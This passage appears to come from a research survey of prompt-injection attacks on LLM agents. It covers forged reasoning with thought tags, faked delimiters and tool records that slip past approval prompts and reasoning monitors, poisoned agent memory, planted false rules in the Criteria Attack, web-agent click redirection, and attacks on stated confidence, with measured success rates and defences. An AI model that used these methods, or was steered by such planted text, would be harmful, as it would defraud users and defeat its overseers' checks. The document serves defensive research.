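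Probes need a model's hidden states, so only the developer can run them on a closed model such as GPT-5, and the evidence there is behavioural. Forged reasoning worked, and removing its style weakened the attack, as expected if role confusion is the cause. The attack also worked on three models from other developers, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2. The weakness is therefore probably not peculiar to OpenAI's training, but these results can't show what happens inside the models.

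The closed models have also changed since. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote, the leading ones could mostly resist CoT Forgery.

In a November 2026 experiment, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues tested two large open models, MiniMax-M2.5 (230 billion parameters) and GLM-5.2 (750 billion), in a ReAct-style loop (*I Think, Therefore I Attack*). They call this kind of forged reasoning "thought injection". The user asked the agent to summarize a business document. Planted text in the document was meant to make the agent either open a remote connection through which an attacker could read secret files, or add a backdoor to a code repository.

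The researchers created the forgery by openly asking each model to do the malicious task and copying its reasoning. They tested each version with and without the tags that mark a model's private thoughts, running each combination 50 times. They read every transcript by hand and counted only attacks that the agent completed.

| Planted text | MiniMax, remote connection | MiniMax, backdoor | GLM, remote connection | GLM, backdoor |
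|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning, with tags | 42% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniMax's reasoning, no tags | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning, with tags | 20% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM's reasoning, no tags | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary request, with or without tags | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary request failed in all 400 runs, so these models had learned to resist plain injections. Forged reasoning worked on MiniMax at most about half the time, and GLM mostly resisted it.

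The tags made a large difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only style matters. On MiniMax, they raised the success rate of text copied from the model's own reasoning about fivefold. The tags may be one more cue that an attacker can forge, like the words "the user says" in the earlier templates. But Ye and colleagues got 56–70% success on OpenAI's models without tags, while untagged text never got above 10% here. In a separate single-turn test without tools, Illendula and colleagues found that tags raised the rate at which GLM-5.3-Flash leaked protected data from 3.8% to 13.4% but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

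The effect may depend partly on how a system turns text into tokens. Hosted services usually break up a typed tag so that the model never sees the real marker, but people running open models may lack that protection. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) proposes a tokenizer for open models that removes the reserved names attackers use to forge these markers. In its tests, this stopped forged turns, while telling the model to treat the message as data stopped only plain-text injections.

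The copied reasoning also contained a worked-out plan for the attack, while the ordinary request did not. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may account for some of the copied reasoning's success. A fairer comparison would present the same plan once as copied reasoning and once as an ordinary request.

Readers of the agent's final answer would often have had no warning of the attack. When MiniMax read its own copied reasoning with tags, it did not mention the planted text in 71% of the remote-connection runs and 68% of the backdoor runs, whether or not the attack succeeded. It failed to mention the ordinary request in only 2% of runs.

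### Whether resistance costs a model its trust in itself

Ye and colleagues don't regard the newer models' resistance as a proper solution. They think current models mostly rely on having learned what attacks look like, rather than recognising tool output as tool output and so ignoring any orders in it. A model that can't tell its own thoughts from imitations can resist forged reasoning only by treating everything that sounds like reasoning as suspect, including its real thoughts.

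They expect three drawbacks. Attackers can keep rewording the forged reasoning until it doesn't look suspicious. The model has to put effort into checking whether its own thoughts are genuine. And if the model no longer reliably acts on its reasoning, people who read that reasoning to understand or monitor the model learn less about what it will do.

There is little evidence so far that models that resist forged reasoning also follow their own reasoning less. Ye and colleagues say the newer models seem to reject forgeries because the text doesn't sound like their own thinking, and charlescye reports an anecdotal link between how well models notice tampering with their own output and how well they resist injection, but neither measured whether these models follow their own reasoning less. A test could adapt the ReAct experiments in the previous section by inserting a thought into a model trained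 against forgery and into one that wasn't, then comparing how often each acts on it.

One answer to this argument is that the check for forged reasoning can happen outside the model, since the program running the agent can identify which text came from a tool. Illendula and colleagues propose a classifier that screens incoming documents for passages in the style of the deployed model's reasoning. The classifier would never receive the model's real reasoning, so it couldn't make the model distrust that reasoning. Ye and colleagues' point about rewording would still apply, and the classifier might flag harmless documents that happen to contain step-by-step reasoning.

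A little self-doubt might be useful in an agent that regularly reads untrusted text. The earlier thought-injection results showed how much damage a single injected thought can do when nothing prompts the model to reconsider. It is an open question how much a model can doubt its reasoning before that reasoning stops being informative.

### Forged records of what the agent has done

An attacker can also forge the record an agent reasons from, without tampering with the reasoning itself. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes a family of attacks in which planted text passes for output from the agent or its tools.

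They divide the data an agent reads into a trusted part $D_T$, such as the sender's address that a mail server attaches, and an untrusted part $D_U$, such as the body of the email. The attacker can add text $D_A$ only to the untrusted part (written $D_U \| D_A$). With the developer's and user's instructions as $I$, an ordinary injection succeeds when the model behaves as if $D_A$ were part of $I$. Agent data injection succeeds when the model behaves as if $D_A$ were part of $D_T$:

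$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\; D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A,\; D_U))$$

The agent keeps doing the user's task, using false information that it has good reason to trust.

The attacker does this by imitating delimiters, the punctuation and tags that mark where one item ends and the next begins. For example, an email body can contain text that looks like the end of that email and the start of another from a colleague. A conventional program would reject a badly formed delimiter, but a language model often accepts one. On GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time with curly quotation marks, 41.8% with escaped straight ones, and 38.8% with dollar signs in their place.

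In the most serious example, a developer asks a coding agent to review a proposed change and merge it if it's safe. The agent reads the description of the change, where the attacker has faked another tool call that fetches the code, along with a harmless-looking result. The model concludes that it has already fetched the code. It reviews the fake version, finds nothing wrong and moves to merge the real one, which is malicious. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

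These tools ask the developer for approval before merging, but the explanation they show is based on the same false record and reads like an account of a normal review. A check on the agent's reasoning would also have trouble detecting the false record, because the reasoning is sound given what the agent thinks it has seen, whereas forged reasoning contains a bad argument that someone could notice.

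The email to the invoice agent could end with a fake supplier lookup that shows the fraudster's account number as the one on file. The agent would compare the two numbers, see that they match, and skip the real lookup.

Choi and colleagues tested six models for this kind of misreading by asking them simple questions about structured records, without a tool loop. The models returned the attacker's data in 31–43% of attacks on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33–100% of attacks on web-page data. Fake items with a complete structure worked much better than loose fragments, which succeeded 12–20% of the time.

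They also ran a ReAct agent on GPT-5.2 through AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools for email, banking, travel and similar tasks. Data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks, while ordinary injected orders succeeded in 0.2% of 935. The comparison somewhat favors the new attack, because the researchers wrote the 108 attacks for this paper, whereas the orders came from an existing benchmark and were of a kind that developers had been training models to resist. Some of the data injection successes were also only wrong answers, such as a false total for a list of transactions. Even so, about half is a high rate for a model that almost never followed injected orders.

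A filter trained to spot injected instructions caught none of the 108 attacks, since they contain no instructions. Adding a short random code that an outsider can't guess to the name of each data field cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. ChatGPT's Atlas browser resisted a related attack on page buttons because it gives each button a random identifier.

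The attacker needs to know the format in which the agent receives its data. Anyone can find this format for tools that run on their own computer. The markers around tool calls are harder to discover when they exist only on the provider's server, but Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the team extracted them from GPT, Claude and Gemini through multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack works. As of July 2026, none had told the researchers of a fix, and there was no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

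### Forged traces in documents and memory

The idea of forging a whole stretch of the loop predates these papers. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, put made-up sequences of thought, action and observation in a project's README file, then asked an agent for deployment commands to see whether it would take the sequences for its own. They left the test out of their final evaluation and give no results. They thought it assumed too strong an attacker, who could plant traces of any length and count on the agent to run several lines of commands exactly as written.

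That objection looks weaker now. Illendula and colleagues planted long passages of reasoning in an ordinary document, and agents with command-line access carried out multi-step attacks.

Forged traces can also last beyond a single run if the agent stores records of past work and retrieves them later. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) plants entries that contain no instructions, only claims that the agent has already validated something. The agent tends to reuse the result without checking again. The invoice agent might find a note, apparently its own, that it verified Harrow Print's new account last month. This attacker has more power than one who can only send an email, because the planted entries also carry false labels that name the agent as their source and mark them as verified.

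The paper's own defence looks for the typical structure of forged entries. According to *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), it stops the original forgeries, but reworded ones succeed about as often as with no defence. The reworded forgeries succeeded 98–100% of the time on two GPT models and 44% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* concludes that the threat grows as models improve, but three models from two developers are too few to show that, and the newer agents in Illendula and colleagues' experiment differed widely in how well they resisted forged reasoning. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* instead proposes checking whether the agent carried out the step an entry describes, regardless of how the entry is worded. This check reduced the forgeries' success rate to zero on all three models.

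## False rules and false evidence that leave the task unchanged

The fake supplier lookup, in the style of Choi and colleagues' attack, would mislead the invoice agent about the facts. A planted note can also give the agent a false rule for judging true facts, for example by redefining what counts as a matching account. Either way, the agent keeps doing the job the employee gave it, so a defence that looks for a change of task has nothing to detect. The best measurements of false rules come from classification tasks that don't involve tools. Experiments with agents have tested related attacks, such as false evidence and false claims about what a task requires.

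### How the Criteria Attack builds a false rule

Liu and colleagues test their idea of reasoning hijacking with a method they call the Criteria Attack. It exploits the fact that few members of a category have every feature typical of it. Much spam has a generic greeting, for example, but some of it greets the recipient by name. If the attack makes a model treat a generic greeting as a requirement for spam, the model will let through spam that uses the recipient's name.

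The attack has four stages:

1. A helper model reads examples with their correct labels and lists the criteria that support each label.
2. The attacker groups similar criteria and keeps one from each group, which leaves about 20 per label.
3. The helper model checks the target item against the criteria for its true label and picks out those it fails.
4. A template presents one or two of the failed criteria as the rule for the whole category, walks through a made-up check of the item, and concludes that it belongs in the other category.

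In symbols, let $x^*$ be the target item, $y^*$ its true label and $\bar{C}_{y^*}$ the shortened list of criteria for that label. If $g(x^*, c)$ is 1 when the item meets criterion $c$ and 0 when it does not, the criteria the attacker can use are

$$M(x^*) = \{\, c \in \bar{C}_{y^*} : g(x^*, c) = 0 \,\}$$

The attacker adds the resulting text $s_i$ to the end of item $x_i$ and leaves the trusted instruction $I$ as it was. Liu and colleagues count success only among items that the model labels correctly without an attack. If $f(I, x_i)$ is the model's label and $S$ is the set of items for which $f(I, x_i) = y_i$, the attack success rate is

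$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{\, i \in S : f(I,\; x_i \,\|\, s_i) \neq y_i \,\}|}{|S|}$$

The made-up check in the fourth stage is forged reasoning, wrapped in tags like those around a model's private thoughts. It ends by stating which label the item should get, which comes close to the direct command that the researchers' definition of reasoning hijacking rules out. To test how much the tags and the conclusion mattered, the researchers removed both and attacked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, on spam detection. The success rate fell only from 96.1% to 92.3%, so the attack does not depend on a disguised order.

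The attacker also does not need real examples from the target system. Criteria drawn from 1,000 emails generated by a language model worked on 97.9% of real emails, slightly more than criteria drawn from the real dataset.

### What the rule and the made-up check each contribute

In the main experiment, the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the larger Qwen3-30B was the helper. The target's task was to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic, film reviews as positive or negative, and emails as spam or legitimate. Each test set had equal numbers of both labels.

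| Planted text | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failed criteria and a made-up check | 89.9% | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| One failed criterion and a made-up check | 86.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Two random criteria and a made-up check | 68.5% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Two failed criteria and no check | 61.6% | 35.3% | 59.2% |

The rule alone changed between a third and three fifths of correct labels, and adding the made-up check raised that by 28 to 43 percentage points. With random criteria, the planted text claimed that the item failed a rule it may well have met. This hardly affected the attack's success on spam, which suggests that Qwen3-4B often accepted the check without repeating it. On reviews, the random version succeeded much less often, so the model did not accept the check as readily there.

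Some of the effect on spam does not come from the rules. When Liu and colleagues appended 201 tokens of meaningless filler to the emails, Gemma-3-27B changed its label on 30.7% of those it had classified correctly. That is large for a baseline they treat as negligible. The filler may have made legitimate emails look more like spam, since the helper model had listed nonsensical phrases among its criteria for spam. The attack without tags or conclusion still beat the filler by about 60 percentage points.

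The toxicity results matter most for an agent with written instructions. The spam prompt did not define spam, but the toxicity prompt defined toxicity to include anything rude, disrespectful or offensive. The planted rule replaced that definition with a narrower one. In one published example, a comment swears at the people of Kansas, and the rule limits toxicity to attacks on personal identity and unfounded accusations. Gemma-3-27B described the language as highly offensive but labeled the comment non-toxic because it fell outside the planted definition. Given the same comment with an ordinary injection, the model pointed out the conflicting instruction and ignored it.

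The researchers also tested five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, as both helper and target. Every target had at least one task on which some helper's attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, but most targets were vulnerable only on some tasks. For instance, gpt-oss-20b mostly resisted attacks on the toxicity task, as did Qwen3-30B on the reviews task.

Model-task pairs with higher ordinary accuracy were more vulnerable (r = 0.616 across 15 pairs). Liu and colleagues think models solve easy tasks by using shortcuts, which a planted shortcut can replace. But the pairs covered only three tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could produce the same correlation.

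### Tests against defences built for goal hijacking

Three of the defences Liu and colleagues tried changed the prompt: a warning that the text may contain malicious instructions, a shorter reminder not to follow commands in it, and a repeat of the task after the text. On Qwen3-4B, these defences lowered the Criteria Attack's success by at most 8.5 points, and repeating the task slightly raised it on two of the three tasks. The defences sometimes worked much better against an ordinary injection that combined several tricks. On Gemma-3-27B, the warning cut that injection's success on reviews from 100% to 1.6%, while the Criteria Attack's success stayed above 90% on every task with every prompt defence.

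On Qwen3-4B, a goal-hijacking method called Topic Attack was stronger than the Criteria Attack. It fakes a conversation that drifts towards the attacker's instruction, and it succeeded 100% of the time on all three tasks, with and without the prompt defences. However, it needed about twice as much text and was less dependable on Gemma-3-27B, where the warning cut its success on reviews to 45.6%.

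Two other defences train the model. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate sections of the prompt and trains the model to follow only instructions in the instruction section. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, teaching it to prefer the answer that follows the legitimate instruction.

| Attack | Toxic comments: StruQ | SecAlign | Negative reviews: StruQ | SecAlign | Spam: StruQ | SecAlign |
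|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria Attack | 47.3% | 15.2% | 56.1% | 22.8% | 58.9% | 55.3% |
| Topic Attack | 12.3% | 15.4% | 7.2% | 3.4% | 39.6% | 84.8% |
| Best of five other goal hijacks | 18.1% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 3.7% | 37.9% | 23.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both defences have a blind spot for false rules. The StruQ results support this, but the SecAlign results are more mixed. Against SecAlign, the Criteria Attack succeeded on about half the items only for spam, where Topic Attack did considerably better, and the two were level on toxicity. Training a model to prefer its legitimate instructions may therefore also give some protection against false rules. The size of that protection is unknown because the comparison lacks success rates for the same models without the defences.

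A further experiment tested whether Gemma-3-27B still did its original job under attack. The researchers added a small extra request to the spam prompt, such as opening with a greeting or replying in JSON. Under the Criteria Attack, the model met three of the four requests 98% of the time. It met the fourth, to report what it could about the sender, 76% of the time, compared with 69% when there was no attack. Under the goal hijacks, it met no request more than 49% of the time. Monitoring for a model that had stopped following its instructions would therefore have missed the Criteria Attack.

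Liu and colleagues found one remaining sign of the Criteria Attack, a drop in the attention the model paid to the original instruction. The drop appeared on all three tasks but was smaller than under goal hijacking. Only someone with access to the model's internals can measure it.

### The same trick on an invoice

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a bill in Harrow Print's name, with the fraudster's own account number on it. The agent looks up the supplier record, sees that the account numbers differ and asks the finance team, as its standing instructions require. So the fraudster adds a note claiming, for example, that a matching company name and order number are enough when a supplier has recently changed banks. The agent makes the same lookup, finds that the name and order number match, and pays the account on the bill.

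A filter that looks for a changed goal would compare the agent's behaviour with the employee's request. The employee asked the agent to handle the invoice, and it read the email, checked the record and paid the approved amount. It used the same tools in the same order as in a run without the attack. Only the account number is different, and the agent gives a reason for that in its thought. A filter that scans the email for instructions would have slightly more evidence, but the note reads like ordinary payment terms.

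This example goes beyond what anyone has measured. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to multi-step agents. There is some reason to think they would, because choosing between paying and asking is itself a classification, and the agent makes it in a thought with the email in its context. The toxicity results also suggest that giving a model a written standard is not enough to stop it from following a false one. But an agent can consult other sources before it acts, and many agents run on far more capable models than those in this study. The note would also have to overcome an explicit instruction to ask the finance team when the numbers differ.

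### Web agents that reason their way to a planted click

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing false rules on working agents. The researchers ran six models from 2025 on copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, Amazon, DoorDash and Upwork. The agent had up to 35 steps, and at each one it received a text outline of the page and chose an action. The researchers wrote 18 ordinary tasks, such as finding a new deadline in an email, and planted 35 different messages in parts of the pages that users can edit. Each message tried to get the agent to click through to an outside site, and a single click counted as a successful attack.

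The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 43%. After a click, the attacker controls everything the agent reads, though nothing has been stolen yet. In 639 runs the agent used up its 35 steps after seeing the planted text. There is no matching count for pages without the text, so it is unclear how often the text was the cause.

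These messages ask for an action, so they are not pure false rules, but many present the click as a step the user's task requires, for example by claiming that nobody can view the content without first accepting some terms. An agent that believes this will click to help the user.

In one published trace, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting negative restaurant reviews when it encountered a fake administrator's notice. It reasoned that the notice was blocking the full reviews and that it had to accept the terms to proceed. In another, DeepSeek-R1 was looking for the deadline in an email and decided that a button would reveal the rest of the message. In a third, GPT-5 scrolled through an email six times and then clicked with no visible reasoning, possibly because the planted text included a request for brief narration.

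The agents resisted inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rejected a friendlier message that offered a shortcut, and told the user that the page looked like spam. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked a link in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another run with the same set-up. Korgul and colleagues suggest that safety training prepares models better for friendly manipulation than for official-sounding notices. This is plausible, but their evidence is a few traces chosen as illustrations, and they don't report how often agents argued for a click before making it.

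The success rates more firmly support the idea that a message works better when it fits the task. The researchers changed up to a fifth of the wording in some messages to mention what the user wanted, such as the details of a meeting. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task, with 210 runs for each figure.

Openly telling the agent to ignore its instructions was the least effective of five techniques, succeeding in 110 of 756 runs (about 15%). Messages that laid out the click as a numbered series of reasoning steps succeeded about 30% of the time. So did messages that ended in a string of meaningless tokens, which shows that the attack could work without a rationale. The form of the link mattered even more. On one email task, three models clicked a button in 46–66% of runs and a text link in 6–9%.

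In this design, the planted message replaced the original text, which probably helped the attacker. When the user wanted to know the room for a calendar event, for example, the message replaced the contents of the event's location field. The room really was missing, so the claim that clicking would reveal it was easier to believe. Someone who creates an event or writes a profile can leave information out this way, but someone who adds one review to a page can't remove the others.

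### Wrong evidence, with no request in it

An agent that relies on what it reads can also go wrong when the text contains no request or rule. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, built a ReAct agent for HotpotQA and Fever, two of the tests from the original ReAct work, and changed only what its tools returned: the right passages, no evidence, or passages from the wrong pages. The agent had eight steps in every case. A smaller test gave the agent a calculator for school arithmetic problems. F1 in the table measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

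| Model and test | Correct results | No results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Fever (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic (accuracy) | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

This study is useful because it compares bad evidence with no results, not just with good evidence. The agents did far worse with bad evidence than when their tools returned nothing.

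Misplaced trust, the explanation Zhang and colleagues give, accounts for only part of this. On Fever, where the agent picks from a few labels, 11% is worse than guessing. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when the passages were wrong. Many of these agents probably kept searching until they ran out of steps, without believing what they had read. Misplaced trust better explains the results for the calculator, whose whole-number outputs the researchers shifted by about 10%. It also better explains those for a version of HotpotQA in which the wrong passages came from related pages, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5.

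The damage shrank when correct evidence arrived later. When the first search returned a related but wrong page and later searches returned normal results, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1, close to its score with good evidence throughout. This is hard to reconcile with a separate test in the same paper, where corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to that model. A single bad result harmed GPT-4o much less.

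Putting a false account number in the email is similar to the case with a later correction, because the invoice agent next sees the right number in the supplier record. A false fact alone is therefore a fairly weak attack, provided the agent still looks up the record. A false rule could do more harm by changing how the agent interprets that record. Nobody has compared the two attacks directly.

Expressing doubt did not protect the agents. On Qwen2.5-7B, first thoughts with more hedging words were associated with failure more often than with success. Similarly, some agents in Nakash and colleagues' study voiced a doubt and then carried out the attack. A prompt warning that tool results might be unreliable raised F1 by only 1.4 to 5.7 points.

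The researchers also tried sending each query twice and discarding the results if they overlapped too little. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8. On Qwen2.5-7B the check let no corrupted results through, but the agent often didn't know the answer without the discarded results. An invoice agent can ask the finance team when it discards a result. Repeating the query would do little against a planted email, though, because the email contains the same text every time the agent opens it, whereas the simulation drew each result independently.

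### A tool that behaves until the last call

Correct results can repair the damage only if the tool supplies them. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls the tool itself, and so has much more power than one who can only send an email. The tool gives sensible answers while the agent tries it out and does harm only when a later call meets hidden conditions, which the paper calls cognitive poisoning. In its example, a search tool works normally, with nothing suspicious in its answers, until a call asks it to export results with cross-checking switched off, matches one of two further settings and leaves out the options that would keep it safe.

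The 1,970 episodes are adapted from tasks in five existing benchmarks. Each has three trial calls to the tool, a proposed final call, and a label for whether that call is safe. The trial calls make an ordinary request, compare identifiers and checksums, and run a consistency check in a sandbox. Each malicious episode has a matching safe one that keeps the same task and interface but restores the missing review or audit setting.

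These episodes test whether a guard that has to allow or block the final call could still prevent the harm once the agent has been persuaded. They don't test whether an agent comes to trust a tool after three good results, because the final call was part of the episode from the start.

Yan and colleagues propose a guard called VISTA-Guard. It condenses the trial calls into a short record that includes counts of warnings, mismatched identifiers and other anomalies. A fine-tuned language model reads this record together with the settings of the final call and estimates the probability that the call is dangerous. The guard blocks the call if the probability reaches a threshold set on the training data. With $A$ for the percentage of malicious calls it accepts and $R$ for the percentage of safe calls it rejects, its score is

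$$G = \max(0,\; 100 - 2A - 1.5R)$$

The best version, built on Mistral-7B, accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of safe ones, for a score of 84.2. Its score ranged from 60.8 to 100 across five splits of the data. GPT-5.4, used as a judge without special training, accepted 22.2% of malicious calls and rejected 80.4% of safe ones, for a score of zero.

The guard rejected fewer safe calls when given both the final call and the trial calls than when given either alone. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected 89.0% of safe calls when given only the final call. With only the trial calls, it rejected 41.1% of safe calls and accepted 12.8% of malicious ones. With both, it rejected 18.8% of safe calls and accepted 4.6% of malicious ones.

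The guard was much less practical with unfamiliar tools. On 9,216 episodes from other benchmarks, it accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of safe ones. This lowered its score to 56.9, compared with 50.3 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

An attacker might also be able to make a malicious tool look safe by having it produce a few harmless errors. In the training data, warnings and mismatched identifiers were associated with safe episodes, apparently because benign tools sometimes glitched while malicious ones behaved too perfectly. Yan and colleagues tested random disturbances to the guard's input and a stealthier rewriting of the final calls, but left attackers who adapt to the guard for later work.

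### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A common defence against injection is to tell or train the agent to ignore instructions in data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that this works only when the user's request settles in advance what the agent will do. In what they call a context-dependent task, the agent's action $a_t$ depends on the preceding observation $o_{t-1}$. Handling an invoice is such a task, because the agent can't decide whether or how much to pay until it has read the email and the record. Of 41 defences they reviewed, published up to October 2025, only seven could support tasks like this without a person stepping in.

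The AgentPI benchmark has 200 cases set in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. It covers five ways a task can depend on what the agent reads, with a matching attack for each.

| What the user asks for | What the planted text does |
|---|---|
| Use a named tool, such as one for a transfer | Orders the agent to use a different tool |
| Take a value from a result, such as the cost of a dinner to split | Adds a false correction to the total |
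| Act only on a condition, such as a balance above $5,000 | Claims that the condition holds, though the balance field shows $100 |
| Work something out, such as which client paid most | Declares the earlier data corrupt and names a different client |
| Follow what a particular field says, such as a cancellation code | Imitates a system error and proposes a transfer instead |

The rule "ignore instructions in data" handles the first attack. In the last case, the user has told the agent to act on what the field says, so applying the rule strictly would make the agent fail the task. The other three attacks can succeed even if the agent never obeys a planted command. The agent needs the cost of the dinner to do its job, and a false total is a number, not an instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually describe injection as data turning into instructions. Here the attacker's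 data stays data, but the agent treats it as trusted input for a tool.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini on 40 cases of each attack. Two of the strongest were Progent, which restricts tool calls according to a written policy, and Melon, which checks how the agent selects its actions. Both cut the success of switched tools and misused delegation to nearly zero, but false values, conditions and conclusions still got through often. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how often. They describe no significant improvement over an agent with no defence, but elsewhere they appear to put success at under 50% for attacks on the agent's logic, compared with over 70% without a defence.

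Even without an attack, the agent using Progent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks. It ran faster than the undefended agent, but only because it gave up early on so many of them. Another defence, Task Shield, checks each action against the user's request. With it, the agent took about three times as long as with no defence.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems let untrusted text fill in the inputs of a tool call but not decide which course of action the agent takes. This would not suit the invoice agent, because a fraudster could still supply the account number, which is an input, and the decision to pay has to depend partly on what the invoice says. Wang and colleagues also say that a defence must verify the inputs. For this agent, that means checking the invoice amount against the approved order and taking the account number from the supplier record.

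## Raising or lowering the agent's stated confidence

A false rule can lead the invoice agent to the wrong account but leave it unsure. That doubt protects the company if the agent sends payments it is unsure about to the finance team, so a fraudster also wants the agent to sound certain. Researchers have shown that they can lower a model's stated confidence. There is less evidence that planted text can raise it, and much of that evidence concerns cases where the model states a wrong conclusion with the same high confidence it would have had in a right one.

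### Stated confidence, token probability and accuracy

Suppose the invoice agent writes that it is 95% sure an account belongs to Harrow Print. This figure is its stated confidence. The model also assigns a probability to each token it writes, and it can assign a very high probability to the tokens "60%". Accuracy is the share of such decisions that turn out to be right, which cannot be measured from a single payment.

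Neither of the model's two numbers is always the better guide to accuracy. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities, but also work in which it shifted with the framing of the prompt. (The paper itself uses stated confidence as a signal to guide an attacker's search.)

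A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error. Sort $N$ decisions into $B$ bins by confidence, and let $n_b$ be the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

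If an agent makes 100 payments, states 95% confidence on each and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 35 percentage points. The measure ignores direction, so too little confidence counts the same as too much. It is also an average, so it can hide a small number of attacks. If the agent states 95% confidence on each of 1,010 payments and gets 950 of the 1,000 honest ones right but only 6 of the 10 attacked ones, its calibration error still looks excellent, at about a third of a percentage point.

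### What an agent's confidence decides

Some agents use their confidence to decide whether to accept an answer. An early ReAct variant, for example, used its tools only when its own sampled answers disagreed. An agent can also use confidence to decide whether to check a second source, such as a supplier record after reading an email, or whether to ask someone before acting.

Mason and Anand (2026) explain in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* why designers rely on the model's own report of its confidence. Checking outputs takes money or staff time, so a system has to choose which ones to check, and the model's expressed doubt is the first signal people use.

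Many agents never produce the numeric confidence score that a confidence gate requires. They note in a thought that the details look right, then proceed. Planted text can influence that thought just as it can influence a score, but there is no threshold to inspect afterwards.

### What a false score costs at a gate

Say that a right payment is worth 1 to the company, a wrong one costs 9, and waiting gains and loses nothing. If $p$ is the probability that a payment is right, the expected value of paying is

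$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 9 = 10p - 9$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9, so the company sets its gate there.

Now suppose planted evidence raises the agent's stated confidence on a group of invoices from 0.6 to 0.95, while its accuracy on them stays at 0.6. The gate opens, and the agent values each payment at $10 \times 0.95 - 9 = +0.5$, although the true expected value is $10 \times 0.6 - 9 = -3.0$. Without the attack, the agent would have waited and lost nothing.

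In this example, the planted text changes the agent's confidence but not its conclusions. A real fraud would usually change both. If all the payments go to the fraudster, accuracy is zero and each payment costs 9, whether the attack raised the agent's confidence to 0.95 or the agent would have been that confident anyway. An attacker can therefore defeat the gate without raising confidence, by making the agent less accurate and relying on it not to notice.

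Lowering confidence does less damage per payment than raising it. If a planted warning cuts the agent's confidence in an honest invoice from a well-founded 0.95 to 0.6, the company waits and forgoes 0.5. But even a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 stops the payment, so the average change in confidence, which most studies report, is a poor guide to how many decisions would cross a gate.

### Attacks that lower stated confidence

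Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, carried out the main study of attacks aimed directly at stated confidence. They looked for small edits to a question that make the model less sure of its answer without changing what the question means. If $X$ is the original question, $\hat{X}$ the edited one, $P$ the prompt that tells the model how to report its confidence, and $C$ the confidence it then states, the attacker solves

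$$\min_{\hat{X}}\; C(\hat{X}, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Sim}(X, \hat{X}) > \tau$$

where $\text{Sim}$ measures similarity of meaning and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity allowed. They also ran versions that edited the system prompt or the worked example in $P$.

Two of the four editing methods begin by deleting each word in turn to find which ones the confidence score depends on most. One then replaces those words with synonyms, and the other mostly misspells them. The remaining two methods make random changes, either common typos or word swaps, substitutions and deletions, and keep those that lower the score.

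Another attack searches for trigger words, a string of 20 words that lowers the model's confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. The search starts with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. It scores each string by how far confidence falls, keeps the best few, and makes new ones by splicing strings together and replacing some words at random. By the paper's formula, 20 rounds take about 36,000 calls to the model, after which the attacker can reuse the string indefinitely. In a second version, GPT-4 writes and revises a natural sentence to use instead of the word string.

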